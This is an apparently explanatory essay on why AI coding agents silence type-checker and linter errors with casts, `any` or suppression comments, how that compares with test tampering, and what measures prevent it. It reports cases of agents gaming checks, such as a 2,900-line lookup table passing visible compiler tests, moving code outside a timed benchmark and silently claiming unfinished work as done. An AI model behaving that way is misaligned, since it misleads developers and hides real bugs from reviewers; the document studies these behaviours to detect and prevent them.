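Sometimes the proper fix adds errors. If every order in the shop should have a discount, the right change is to make the property required. This removes the error in `finalPrice`, but the checker then reports every place that creates an order without a discount, perhaps twenty across the project. Adding an exclamation mark instead removes the original error without producing new ones. An agent that judges its progress by the number of errors will treat the proper fix as a step backwards.

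Le thinks three habits discourage agents from changing shared types. Agents avoid changes that might break code elsewhere, which is sensible in Python, where the damage may not show until the program runs. They avoid having to update every place that uses the type. They also avoid changing types that might describe stored data or configuration files, because such a change can break a running system. He has seen an agent object that a new field would mean extending several other types, then look for the simplest alternative. He thinks agents do this work well, because the compiler lists every place to update and most of the updates are mechanical. He also reports that an agent's original reasons for a design tend to be lost when the harness summarises a long conversation to save context.

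Le describes only his own sessions, in Haskell. What an agent writes about its reasons also isn't reliable evidence of what caused its behaviour. His account doesn't fit TypeScript developers' complaints that agents mark existing fields as optional, because avoiding changes to shared types would explain a cast at the call site but not a looser shared type.

Instructions can also lead assistants to suppress errors. An assistant can satisfy "Make the build pass" with a suppression. "Fix the type errors without changing behaviour" is stricter, but for some errors only a suppression satisfies it. *AgenticTyper*, the system for adding types to old projects, converts the code to JavaScript after each edit, compares the result with the original and alerts the agent to any difference. In the discount function, using 0 for a missing discount would trigger the alert, but a suppression comment would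 not. The designers therefore tell agents to insert `@ts-expect-error` when they can't resolve an error without changing behaviour, and to mark real bugs for a person to review. A developer who gives the stricter instruction in a chat window creates the same conflict between fixing errors and preserving behaviour, but usually doesn't ask the assistant to mark bugs for review.

Clear rules against suppression don't always prevent it, so the wording of requests may not be the main cause. In the CLAUDE.md post, the agent added a cast although the project's standing instructions were to prefer static types to guessing. No study seems to have compared how often agents suppress the same type errors under different instructions.

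### How direct is the evidence?

The companies that make the models could partly settle why assistants do this, because they can examine training runs that outsiders never see. They publish some of their findings in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists reward hacking among the subjects of its alignment assessment. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two new examples. In one, the model moved a calculation into a function that ran outside the timed part of a speed test. In the other, it trained a forecasting model on the data that the grader used to test it. Neither example involves a static check, but Anthropic or OpenAI may report a count of silenced checks elsewhere in their cards.

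The working loop has the strongest support, because the agents' behaviour changed when Wynter changed one part of the feedback. However, the shortcut in that experiment was deletion rather than suppression. The evidence on training is also experimental, but almost all of it comes from tests and leaked solutions, so applying it to type checkers and linters is an inference. Ronacher and Le worked with type checkers and compilers, but without controls or counts. Imitation is the weakest explanation, because the case for it rests on the training data containing suppressions.

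Wynter's design would work for static checks with few changes. Agents would get the same set of type errors twice, once with an ordinary checker and once with a checker that also reports every new suppression as an error. If they then repaired most of the errors they had previously silenced, the likelier cause would be that suppression takes less effort than repair. If they gave up or left the errors in place, the likelier cause would be that the errors were too hard for them to fix.

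## Is silencing a check the same as tampering with a test?

Most of the experiments on why agents take shortcuts involved tests or deleted code, so how far their findings apply to silenced checks depends on how similar the shortcuts are. Silencing a check and tampering with a test both get a check to pass by changing something other than the faulty code. The main difference seems to be how often each is justified.

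### What a passing gate depends on

The result of a gate depends on the code, the checks that run on it, and the settings that decide which checks run and which results count:

result = gate(code, checks, settings)

A developer who asks an agent to get a failing build to pass wants it to change the code, not the checks or settings. An agent that skips the failing test changes the checks, and one that turns off `strictNullChecks` changes the settings. Either way, the build passes but the program behaves as it did before.

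Suppose the shop has decided that a missing discount means no discount, and someone has written a test for it with Jest, a JavaScript testing tool:

```ts
test("an order without a discount costs 100", () => {
  expect(finalPrice({})).toBe(100);
});
```

The test fails because the function returns `NaN`. An agent can make it pass by replacing `toBe(100)` with `toBeDefined()`, which accepts every value except `undefined`, including `NaN`. The test still runs, but it no longer checks the price. Giving the order the type `any` has much the same effect on the type checker, which still runs but accepts almost any use of the order.

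| What the agent does | Static check | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores one result | `// @ts-ignore` above the line | `test.skip` on the failing test |
| Declares the failure expected | `// @ts-expect-error` above the line | `test.failing` on the failing test |
| Makes the check accept more | `any` instead of a precise type | `toBeDefined()` instead of `toBe(100)` |
| Switches off many checks at once | `"strictNullChecks": false` | Excluding a directory of tests |
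| Ignores the exit code | `continue-on-error: true` on the type check | `continue-on-error: true` on the test run |
| Fits the code to the check | Using 0 for a missing discount without finding out what it means | Returning 80 for every order because the only test expects 80 |

*The Verification Horizon* lists several entries from the right-hand column as tampering, including weakened assertions, newly skipped tests and changes to which tests run.

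The two aren't exactly the same, because types are part of the code. If every order should have a discount, the proper repair is to make the property required, although this also changes what the checker accepts. Tests usually have their own files, so an agent's edits to them are easier to spot, but those edits can also be right. If the shop introduced a standard rate for orders without a discount, the test that expects 100 would be out of date. An edit alone doesn't show whether an agent cheated.

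### Do tests lack an off switch?

Suppressing warnings and skipping tests are both documented features. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 46% of developers said they suppress warnings, and the Java annotations that Liargkovas and colleagues collected have a field for the reason. In pytest, a popular testing tool for Python, a programmer can also skip a test and give a reason, or mark it as expected to fail. A strict setting makes the run fail if a test marked as expected to fail passes, much as `@ts-expect-error` produces an error when there is no longer a type error to suppress.

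Suppression comments can also be found with a text search. Hu and colleagues found theirs with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. The same kind of search finds skipped tests. It doesn't work for weakened types such as `Record<string, number>` or assertions such as `toBeDefined()`, because both also appear in legitimate code.

A diagnostic can be a false positive, and sometimes obeying it would do damage. *CodeCureAgent* describes a Java project in which SonarQube reported a private field as unused and recommended deleting it. Code generated by the Lombok library used the field, so deleting it would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube recognises this case.

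Tests can also reject correct code. The Qwen researchers found tests in their training data that checked something unrelated to the task, and others whose expected output was a typo. In one repair, CodeCureAgent corrected how a Java program ended its lines of output, and a test that simulated Windows then failed. The test had split the text at the wrong character, so the agent corrected the test too. A monitor that flagged every test edit would have flagged this correction. No study seems to have compared how often diagnostics and test failures are wrong in the same projects.

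The clearest difference is that a failing test shows the program gives an unexpected result for a particular input, while a diagnostic reports that such an input may exist. If the shop removes all orders without a discount before it calculates prices, the type error in `finalPrice` never matters at runtime. A test can also use an input that never occurs in practice, but somebody chose that input, usually because they thought it mattered. Skipping a failing test therefore usually needs a better reason than suppressing a diagnostic.

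### How likely is a suppression to be justified?

In *LLMs Will Cheese Your Types*, Justin Le puts tests and static checks in the same class. His list of risky decisions includes disabling a failing test, feeding a test junk data, making a function behave differently when it is being tested, and suppressing warnings. He accepts that a person might have a good reason for some of these, but he judges a suppression by how likely it is to be legitimate given that an assistant attempted it.

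He sorts cases into four groups by whether a suppression would be legitimate and whether the assistant attempts it. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument. In both columns, the assistant suppresses 80% of the diagnostics that can legitimately be suppressed and 20% of the rest.

| Invented example | 1,000 type errors, 50 of which deserve suppression | 1,000 linter warnings, 300 of which deserve suppression |
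|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and attempted | 40 | 240 |
| Not legitimate, but attempted | 190 | 140 |
| Legitimate, but not attempted | 10 | 60 |
| Neither | 760 | 560 |
| Legitimate share of attempted suppressions | 40 / 230 = 17% | 240 / 380 = 63% |

The agent has the same habits in both cases, yet most of its suppressions are wrong in the first project and right in the second. In general,

P(legitimate | attempted) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b),

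where p is the share of diagnostics that deserve suppression, a is the share of those that the agent suppresses, and b is the share of the others that it suppresses. The result depends on the tool and the project as well as on the agent.

Le's impression is that the assistant is taking the easy way out "99% of the time". He also thinks assistants can't tell a reasoned exception from a convenient one. If so, a equals b and the probability is p, so his estimate implies that about 1% of the diagnostics in his projects deserve suppression. That is believable for Haskell code that he designed around strict types.

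People using a noisier tool do much better than 1%. In the Java study by Liargkovas and colleagues, about 70% of the sampled suppressions left no real problem in place. The comparison is rough because the languages, tools and judges all differed.

Le would allow suppressions but wants a person to add them, and says his position will change as the probability approaches 1. He also admits to the opposite mistake of refusing a justified exception on principle, which he thinks people make more often than assistants do.

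How close to 1 the probability must get depends on how long checking takes and how much harm a wrongly hidden error does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that checking a suppression takes two minutes and a wrongly hidden error wastes an hour on average. If the person checking always spots the mistake, checking saves time as long as more than one suppression in 30 is wrong, so a project could stop checking only when at least 97% were legitimate. For a naming rule, where a mistake does almost no harm, it could stop at a much lower percentage.

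### When suppression is the job

CodeCureAgent shows how well an agent can judge suppressions when that is its assigned task. It classifies each SonarQube warning before fixing or suppressing it. To do this, it reads the rule's documentation and the surrounding code, then considers whether the rule really applies, whether the developer might have violated it on purpose, and whether the warning can be fixed without breaking something.

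In one case, a method checked whether one version was newer than another by calling the opposite method with the two arguments swapped. SonarQube warned that the order looked wrong. The agent looked up every use of both methods, concluded that the swap was intentional, and added a `//NOSONAR` comment saying so. Its instructions recommend this comment, which covers one line, over an annotation, which covers a whole method or class and could hide later warnings.

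The researchers ran the agent on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, and it suppressed or tried to suppress 304 of them. They checked 291 of its decisions by hand, one for each rule in the sample. The agent had judged 100 of these warnings false, but 19 of them were valid. It had judged the other 191 valid and was wrong about five. Overall, 91.8% of the checked decisions were right.

In Le's terms, 81% of the agent's checked suppressions were legitimate. The agent recognised 94% of the warnings that deserved suppression (81 of 86) and wrongly suppressed 9% of the others (19 of 205). If it kept those rates in a project where only 5% of warnings deserved suppression, the legitimate share would fall to about 35%. So even an agent that investigates each warning can produce mostly bad suppressions if few warnings deserve suppression.

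These figures come from one programming language, one analysis tool and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. One researcher did most of the checking. Taking one warning per rule also gives rare rules more weight than they have in practice. The method would work just as well for newer models.

Automatic checks did not help catch the wrong suppressions. The system accepts a change only if the project still builds, the warning is gone, no new warnings appear, and all the tests pass. Of the 304 suppressions, 303 met these conditions. A comment that silences a valid warning will normally meet them, since it removes the warning and leaves the program unchanged. For that reason, *CodeCureAgent* treats a wrong suppression as a milder mistake than a wrong repair, which can break working code. The same defence would apply to a skipped test, which doesn't change the program either.

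### What experiments on tests suggest

Experiments from 2026 suggest that deliberate cheating on tests is less common than ordinary failure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a specification and tests that each checked one feature, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. The paper calls the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

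The most blatant exploit came from Codex, which was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and put the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that chose between the attempts kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

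Exploits like this were rare in the programs that Zhao and colleagues classified. Far more often, features that worked separately failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this failure as deliberate, but it still counts towards the gap between visible and hidden test results.

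Another of their cases involves static checks directly. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler under human supervision, using a large set of test programs that were all valid C. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests in SpecBench and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that stored the text "hello" in a numeric variable. The compiler lacked these checks because no test had required them, not because anyone had silenced them.

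*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) looked more closely at what agents say about their work. Parikh gave 14 combinations of model and harness a small repository and a one-line instruction. Each repository contained a proper solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a hidden check. In one kind of scenario, a test and the code conflicted, and the agent had to find out which was wrong. Parikh compared the changes on disk with what the agent said it had changed.

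In 12 runs, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, did so twice. Twelve runs is a small sample, and an agent that did this one time in five would still show no cases about 7% of the time.

The configurations differed much more when the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. In six replies each, Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 always mentioned the contradiction if they went along with the user, while Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently every time. When Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Gemini CLI, it went along silently in only three of six replies. A developer who insists that a real type error is a false alarm puts an agent in a similar position, so its reply may also depend on the harness.

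Neither experiment measured suppression. Zhao and colleagues scored programs by tests alone and say the failures they study come from how agents structure software, not from altered tests. Parikh's questions concern unfinished work, tests and users' false claims. The rates from either study could be too high or too low for type checkers and linters. Suppression might be more common than weakening a test because a suppression comment is a smaller and more accepted edit, but agents may also find many type errors easy to fix instead of suppressing them.

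Tampering with tests is not always rare either. In the training data behind *The Verification Horizon*, an automated review flagged 3.69% of a Qwen model's attempts for tampering with the tests' expected results. Some of those edits may have been legitimate.

The methods are easier to transfer. Parikh's comparison of an agent's changes with its account of them would work for an agent that adds `@ts-ignore` and reports the error as fixed. SpecBench's ordinary failures have a counterpart in typed code, such as replacing a missing discount with 0 without finding out what the missing value means. If the same pattern holds, wrong repairs of this kind will outnumber suppressions, but nobody seems to have tested that. Researchers could compare test tampering and suppression directly by giving the same agents tasks with one failing test and one type error, both within their ability to fix, and counting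 how often they silenced each.

### When does a suppression count as reward hacking?

Researchers disagree on whether an agent must know its solution is wrong for it to count as reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts solutions that pass the tests although the agent recognises them as incorrect. Zhao and colleagues measure only the outcome, so they also count honest failures. The Qwen researchers look at how the agent reached its solution, even if the final code passes. A wrong suppression always counts under Zhao and colleagues' definition, but only sometimes under the other two.

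For a single suppression, it seems fair to speak of reward hacking when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The agent was trying to make the check pass.
2. The diagnostic was right. If someone restores the check, the message comes back, and a person who reads the code agrees that there is a real problem.
3. The agent recognised the problem, or made no serious attempt to find out whether there was one.
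4. The agent presented the result as a fix, or said nothing about the suppression.

An `any` in a first draft fails the first condition because there was no error to clear. The ignore comments that Cursor may have inserted whenever a user saved a file also fail it. CodeCureAgent's 19 wrong suppressions meet the first two conditions, but most of them look like mistakes because the agent had investigated and given its reasons. Whether they meet the third condition is still a matter of judgement, because the agent ignored or contradicted information it already had in 11 of its 24 wrong decisions.

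The cast in the CLAUDE.md post comes closer, because it silenced a real error against written instructions. Whether it meets the fourth condition depends on what the agent said before the author asked about the cast. Le's example with `-Wno-incomplete-patterns` depends on whether the missing case can occur, and whether the assistant had checked before claiming that it couldn't.

The third condition is the hardest for a reviewer to judge. A finished pull request shows the comment but not whether the agent looked at the other files first, so the reviewer needs the session log.

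The fourth condition matters to the developer, who can still fix an error that the agent has reported. It doesn't affect a training reward based only on tests or checks, since an agent gets the same score whether it admits to a suppression or hides it. The paper on escalation channels cites OpenAI's review of an evaluation that went wrong, which lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as a contributing cause. For an agent that can't resolve a type error, an `@ts-expect-error` with an honest explanation could be such an exit if somebody reads it.

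## What happens to the protection the checks gave?

A later reader can learn from an honest comment beside a suppression that the error exists, but the checker still doesn't report it. The loss of checking often extends beyond the commented line. Depending on how the assistant cleared the error, it can affect other functions, hide later mistakes, or cover the whole project. The check passes in every case, so the people and programs that rely on the result don't see that it now covers less.

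### Other functions that use the result

Suppose an assistant clears the discount error by giving both the order and the result the type `any`.

```ts
function finalPrice(order: any): any {
  return 100 - order.discount;
}
```

Three other functions in the shop use the price.

```ts
function checkoutTotal(order: Order, shipping: number): number {
  const price = finalPrice(order);
  return price.amount + shipping;
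}

function priceLabel(order: Order): string {
  const price = finalPrice(order);
  return price.toFixd(2) + " EUR";
}

function cartPrices(orders: Order[]) {
  return orders.map(order => finalPrice(order));
}
```

The first two contain mistakes. The price is a plain number and has no property called `amount`, and `toFixd` is a misspelling of `toFixed`, which rounds a number for display. The checker would report both mistakes if `finalPrice` returned a number, but with `any` it reports neither.

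| Function | What the checker no longer checks | What happens when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| `checkoutTotal` | `price`, `price.amount`, `price.amount + shipping`, and whether the result is a number | `price.amount` is undefined, so the total is NaN |
| `priceLabel` | `price`, `price.toFixd` and `price.toFixd(2)` | The program crashes |
| `cartPrices` | `finalPrice(order)` and every element of the list | It returns a list of prices |

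The `any` stops spreading where the code gives the checker a definite type again. `checkoutTotal` declares that it returns a number, so type checking resumes in the code that calls it, although the number is NaN. `priceLabel` joins a value to a string, which always gives a string. But `cartPrices` doesn't declare a return type, so the compiler infers a list of `any`. A fourth function could then read `cartPrices(orders)[0].currency`, which doesn't exist, and pass the check.

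A reviewer reading the assistant's diff sees two uses of `any` in one function but not the function's three callers, none of which contains the word. Counts of `any`, such as the one by Lee and colleagues, are therefore a poor measure of how much code goes unchecked. An `any` in a function that the whole program calls leaves far more code unchecked than one in a function with a single caller.

### Errors that arrive after the comment

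A suppression comment can stay in the code after the error it was meant for is gone. Say the assistant puts `@ts-ignore` above the subtraction in January. In March the team makes the discount property required on every order, which removes the original error, but nobody deletes the comment. In June somebody adds the delivery fee, which the shop stores as text.

```ts
interface Order {
  discount: number;
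  deliveryFee: string;
}

function finalPrice(order: Order): number {
  // @ts-ignore
  return 100 - order.discount + order.deliveryFee;
}
```

The comment suppresses the type checker's error that the function returns text instead of the declared number, so the change passes. For an order of 100 with a discount of 20 and a delivery fee of "5", JavaScript subtracts first, gets 80, and then joins 80 and "5" into "805", when the customer should pay 85.

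The assistant did nothing wrong in June, and the person who added the fee may never have wondered what the comment was for. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in real projects. They examined 1,537 histories, each following one suppression comment from the commit that added it to its removal or to the newest version. In 59 of them (3.8%), the comment hid later warnings, at least 184 in total.

These figures may be low for TypeScript, because the Pylint suppressions that Hu and colleagues tracked each covered one kind of warning. A comment about naming could hide later naming problems but not a wrong type, while `@ts-ignore` isn't limited to one kind of error. Hu and colleagues also found that suppressions usually either disappear within a few months or stay for a long time, so a comment that nobody removes early has plenty of time to hide new problems.

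### One setting and every file

If the assistant turns off `strictNullChecks` instead, the checker stops reporting the discount error and every error of the same kind elsewhere. The comments below show the messages it would have printed for three unrelated files.

```ts
// stock.ts
const item = stock.find(item => item.id === id);
item.quantity -= 1;        // 'item' is possibly 'undefined'

// newsletter.ts
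const match = address.match(/@(.+)$/);
const domain = match[1];   // 'match' is possibly 'null'

// page.ts
const form = document.querySelector("form");
form.submit();             // 'form' is possibly 'null'
```

Each of these lines crashes when what it looks for is missing. A reviewer who approves the settings change sees one altered line and none of this code. Files written later lose the check too. If the team tries to turn it back on after a year, the checker will print a year's worth of errors at once, which gives the team a reason to leave it off.

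Suppressions written by people show the same difference in reach. Liargkovas and colleagues found that a project typically suppresses only a small portion of the bug patterns its tool can detect, but that entries in configuration files usually cover larger groups of warnings than annotations in the code.

Null checks also seem worth having. *Case Study*, a supplement to Gao, Bird and Barr's (2016) experiment on 400 JavaScript bugs, looks more closely at the bugs that TypeScript 2.0 would have caught and version 1.8 would not. Strict null checks, introduced in version 2.0, are a likely reason for the difference. A project that turns them off gives up much of what that version added.

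### What a passing check still tells people

The earlier version has an optional discount, an `@ts-ignore` above the subtraction, and `number` as the return type. A month later, a developer asks a different agent to add up a shopping cart.

```ts
function cartTotal(orders: Order[]): number {
  return orders.reduce((sum, order) => sum + finalPrice(order), 0);
}
```

The agent reads that `finalPrice` returns a number, writes the function, runs the type checker and gets no errors. Its own code is fine, but if one order in the cart has no discount, the total for the whole cart is NaN. The declared type isn't strictly wrong, because TypeScript counts NaN as a number.

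A passing check becomes less reliable when assistants silence errors instead of fixing them. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 changes contain a type error, and the checker reports 9 of them. If developers fix all 9 before merging, 1 change still contains an error. If assistants fix 6 and silence 3, 4 changes do. In both cases, all 100 changes have the same green mark and a chart of type errors per project shows zero, so people who rely on the mark see no reason to trust it less.

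The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that reviewers rely on check results. AI models increasingly use them too. In a review of its past year, ESLint (2026) reports that GitHub connected the linter to Copilot's code review in November 2025, as a public preview, so that Copilot can point out rule violations before a merge. The project also released a package that lets AI models query the linter directly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

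ESLint normally doesn't report a violation that an `eslint-disable` comment covers, so an AI reviewer that relies on ESLint's findings has one fewer reason to look at the line. The reviewer can still notice the comment if it reads the diff, but an agent that returns to the project months later and checks only the linter's findings won't see it.

### How many bugs a type checker catches

The harm from switching off a check depends on what the check would have caught. The best-known estimate for type checkers comes from the 2017 paper *To Type or Not to Type?*, which found that they would have caught 15% of 400 bugs. Gao, Bird and Barr added types to the code as it stood just before each fix, then tested it with both TypeScript and Flow, Facebook's type checker for JavaScript. (The 2022 comparison by Bogner and Merkel has almost the same title.)

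With a sample of 400 bugs, sampling error alone gives a range of about 11.5% to 18.5% for the true share. The raters' judgement added some uncertainty, because they had to decide whether a reasonable annotation would have exposed each bug. Gao and colleagues made 160 of these decisions on a sample of 80 bugs, one for each bug with each of the two checkers, and were unanimous on 138.

The 15% applies to code where a researcher had written careful types and nobody had silenced the checker. It can't be used to estimate the harm per suppression. A suppression marks a place where the checker has already found something suspicious, so a real bug is more likely there than on a random line, but many of the messages that people suppress are wrong or unimportant.

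### Do projects with less `any` have fewer bugs?

Bogner and Merkel's *To Type or Not to Type?* compared 604 web applications from GitHub, 299 in JavaScript and 305 in TypeScript, with over 16 million lines of code in total. The TypeScript projects had about half as many code smells (patterns that make code harder to maintain) per line and were easier to understand by a standard measure of complexity.

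The TypeScript projects did not have fewer bugs than the JavaScript projects. On average, 20.6% of their commits fixed a bug, compared with 12.6% for JavaScript, and their bug reports stayed open for 33.0 days, against 31.9. Bogner and Merkel suggest that teams may choose TypeScript for more complicated projects, or that TypeScript teams may document their bugs more thoroughly, but they find neither explanation fully convincing.

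Within the TypeScript projects, the study counted uses of `any` per line and compared each project's rank on that count with its rank on four quality measures. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

| Measure | Correlation with `any` per line | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells per line | 0.26 | Yes |
| Complexity per line | 0.19 | Yes |
| Time to resolve a bug report | 0.17 | Yes |
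| Share of commits that fix bugs | −0.04 | No |

Projects with less `any` had somewhat cleaner code and resolved bugs somewhat faster, but bug fixes didn't make up a smaller share of their commits. The correlations are weak and don't show that `any` caused the differences, since careful teams may both avoid `any` and write cleaner code. Bogner and Merkel concluded that developers don't always need to avoid `any`.

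Bogner and Merkel also write that their findings on bugs directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues. But both can be right, because the expected effect is small. Suppose that 100 bugs would reach the public version of a project without type checking, and that a checker prevents 15 of them. If `any` switches the checker off in a fifth of the code, and the bugs are spread evenly, 3 of the 15 get through. The project then has 88 public bugs instead of 85, an increase of 3.5%. Projects differ by far more than that for other reasons. With fewer than 300 projects and their strict significance threshold, a correlation below about 0.15 would not have counted as significant.

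The share of commits that fix bugs is also an imprecise measure. It rises if a team commits its fixes separately and falls if the team commits other changes more often, even if the number of bugs stays the same.

The count of `any` may also be too low. Bogner and Merkel replaced each project's ESLint settings with their own, so the count included projects that had turned off the rule against `any`. But they don't mention overriding suppression comments, which ESLint obeys by default. If a programmer silenced the rule on a line containing `any`, the count probably missed it.

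Both studies predate coding agents, and TypeScript has gained many checks since 2017. In a newer classification of 633 bugs in TypeScript projects, by Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner, only about 12% were type errors, which fits the small effect in the example above. The classification doesn't include how much code in those projects went unchecked, so it can't show whether a line typed as `any` is more likely to contain a bug.

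### What 302,600 commits by assistants show

Researchers measure the quality of AI-written code with the same kinds of tools that the gates use. The largest such study covered here is *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), by Liu, Widyasari and colleagues. They searched public projects with at least 100 GitHub stars for commits with traces of five assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin). They found 302,579 such commits that changed Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code, in 6,299 repositories.

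For each commit, they ran the same tools on the changed files from before and after it. They used ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, Pylint for Python, and Semgrep, which scans for risky code patterns, to find security problems in all three languages. They then matched the two lists of issues, allowing for lines that had moved. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only after the commit and on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it appeared only before.

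The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Code smells made up 89.3% of them, errors that could make the program fail 6.0%, and security issues 4.7%. Only 27,677 commits (9.1%) introduced any at all, with an average of 17.5 each. The share ranged from 7.5% of commits for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. (The abstract of one version of the paper gives more than 15% for every assistant, which doesn't fit these counts.)

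Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the newest version of its project. Of the 464,900 issues they had data for, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, with some variation in between. This suggests that developers remove most issues early or not at all, similar to what Hu and colleagues found for suppressions.

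Two of the researchers checked samples by hand and found that about 86% of the issues were genuine and about 85% of the survival labels were correct. The study doesn't compare these results with human code, because people often use an assistant without leaving a trace, so it is hard to assemble a purely human group. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that code smells in human-written code can also stay for a long time, so the 22.7% isn't necessarily high.

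In one of their examples, Claude added an unused variable to Stirling-PDF, a tool for editing PDF files, and a maintainer removed it the next day in a commit called "Fix TypeScript linting error". If Claude had also added a comment to silence the linter, the maintainer would have had no lint error to fix.

Liu and colleagues don't say whether their tools obeyed suppression comments. ESLint, Pylint and Semgrep obey them by default, so unless the researchers changed this, the tools would have left out suppressed issues and distorted the results.

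| What happens to the code | Issues before | Issues after | How the study would count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commit adds a faulty line | 0 | 1 | 1 introduced |
| A commit adds a faulty line with a suppression comment | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| A commit adds a suppression comment to an old faulty line | 1 | 0 | 1 fixed |
| A commit adds `/* eslint-disable */` to a file with 40 issues | 40 | 0 | 40 fixed |
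| Somebody later suppresses an issue that a commit introduced | 1 | 0 | The issue did not survive |

A study like this would therefore miss some of the defects that assistants write and also credit them with repairs they never made. The second error could reverse one of the main findings of Liu and colleagues, that assistants fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748). The difference is 7,069, so if more than about 1.6% of the apparent fixes were really suppressions, the assistants introduced more smells than they fixed.

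The researchers also didn't run a type checker, and they left out configuration files. None of their tools is designed to find a type error like the missing discount. If an assistant had silenced it with `@ts-ignore`, `any` or a change to `tsconfig.json`, the error would not have appeared in the study. The 484,366 issues therefore include very little of what this kind of suppression hides.

Measuring how far suppression comments distort the count would be fairly easy, because Liu and colleagues published their data and code. ESLint's `--no-inline-config` option makes it ignore such comments, and Semgrep has a similar option. Someone could rerun the analysis with these options and subtract the old totals from the new ones. The difference would be a large-scale count of silenced issues in code written by assistants, at least for linter rules and security patterns.

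*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) shows that some security scanners also drop findings on lines with a suppression comment, without indicating this in their reports.

### Are most suppressed diagnostics trivial?

Much of what people suppress could never cause a fault, because many linter rules concern style. One Pylint rule on names accounted for 639 of the 7,357 suppressions that Hu and colleagues counted. Most of the issues that Liu and colleagues found were code smells such as unused variables. If an assistant suppresses a warning about a variable called "l", the program runs exactly as before, and Bogner and Merkel's results give no reason to expect more bugs.

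The objection is strong for linters but weaker for type checkers such as mypy, whose rules mostly concern mistakes like the one that put NaN on the invoice. Even in the Java study, where people decided what to suppress, a sizeable minority of the suppressions left a real problem in place.

Suppressing a trivial diagnostic can also hide more serious ones. If an assistant adds a bare `/* eslint-disable */` at the top of a file to silence an unused-variable warning, it also turns off the rule that catches duplicate keys in an object, which can silently overwrite a setting. A comment that disables only the named rule avoids most of this harm, as do many of the suppressions people write.

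No study discussed here has linked suppressions to faults in running software. Gao and colleagues' method could do this with one change. Researchers would collect faults that reached users, for example from a company's incident reports, and go back to the version that was running at the time. They would remove the suppression comments, replace `any` with `unknown` and restore the strict settings, instead of adding annotations as Gao and colleagues did. They would then run the checker and see whether it reported an error where the fault began. For the invoice, it would report that the discount is possibly undefined, on the line that somebody later had to correct.

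Removing suppressions always produces some errors, so the researchers would also need a comparison. They could pick lines of similar age and size from the same files that had never caused a fault, and count how often the checker reported an error there. If, hypothetically, the checker reported an error on the faulty line in 20 of 400 incidents and on 4 of 400 comparison lines, suppressions would have hidden a warning in 5% of the incidents, five times the rate on the comparison lines.

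Some of that difference could come from the code itself, since people and assistants both tend to suppress errors in code that is hard to understand, which probably has more faults anyway. Comparing suppressed lines with lines where somebody fixed the same reported error would partly correct for this. The 5% would also be a maximum for those incidents, because the developer who saw the warning might have used 0 for every missing discount and sent out a different wrong invoice.

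## What prevents it, and how well does each measure work?

No published experiment seems to have tested a way to stop agents from silencing static checks. The closest evidence comes from Wynter's study of deleted code and from an experiment that gave agents a way to report faulty tests. The rest is tool documentation and practitioners' advice, which explain how measures work but not how often agents bypass them. The easiest measure is to tell the agent not to suppress errors, and the strongest is to keep the check and its settings where the agent can't change them.

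### Written instructions

Most harnesses load a rules file at the start of each session. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, the Codex command-line tool collects every AGENTS.md file between the top of the project and the folder it is working in, up to a size limit, and places them ahead of the developer's request. The shop's file might contain this:

```md
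## Type errors
- Fix the cause. Don't clear an error with `any`, a cast, `!`,
  `@ts-ignore` or `eslint-disable`.
- Don't edit tsconfig.json or eslint.config.js.
- An order without a discount costs the full price.
- If you can't fix an error, leave it in place and report it.
```

The third rule may be the most useful, because no checker can tell the agent what a missing discount means.

OpenAI gives similar advice in its recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, which tells the model to avoid unnecessary casts such as `as any` and `as unknown as`, and to prefer proper types and guards (tests that establish a value's type). OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* repeats this. The recommended prompt doesn't mention suppression comments or settings files, and the model has to judge which casts are unnecessary. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Prompt Library* (2026) has a stricter prompt for turning on `strict`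 in an existing project, which forbids both `any` and `as unknown as T`.

Rules files take up context, and they seem to work less well as they grow. Anthropic warns that Claude ignores instructions in a bloated CLAUDE.md, and says that if Claude keeps breaking a rule, the file may be too long. But Anthropic also advises teams to add a line whenever Claude makes a mistake, which lengthens the file unless somebody prunes it.

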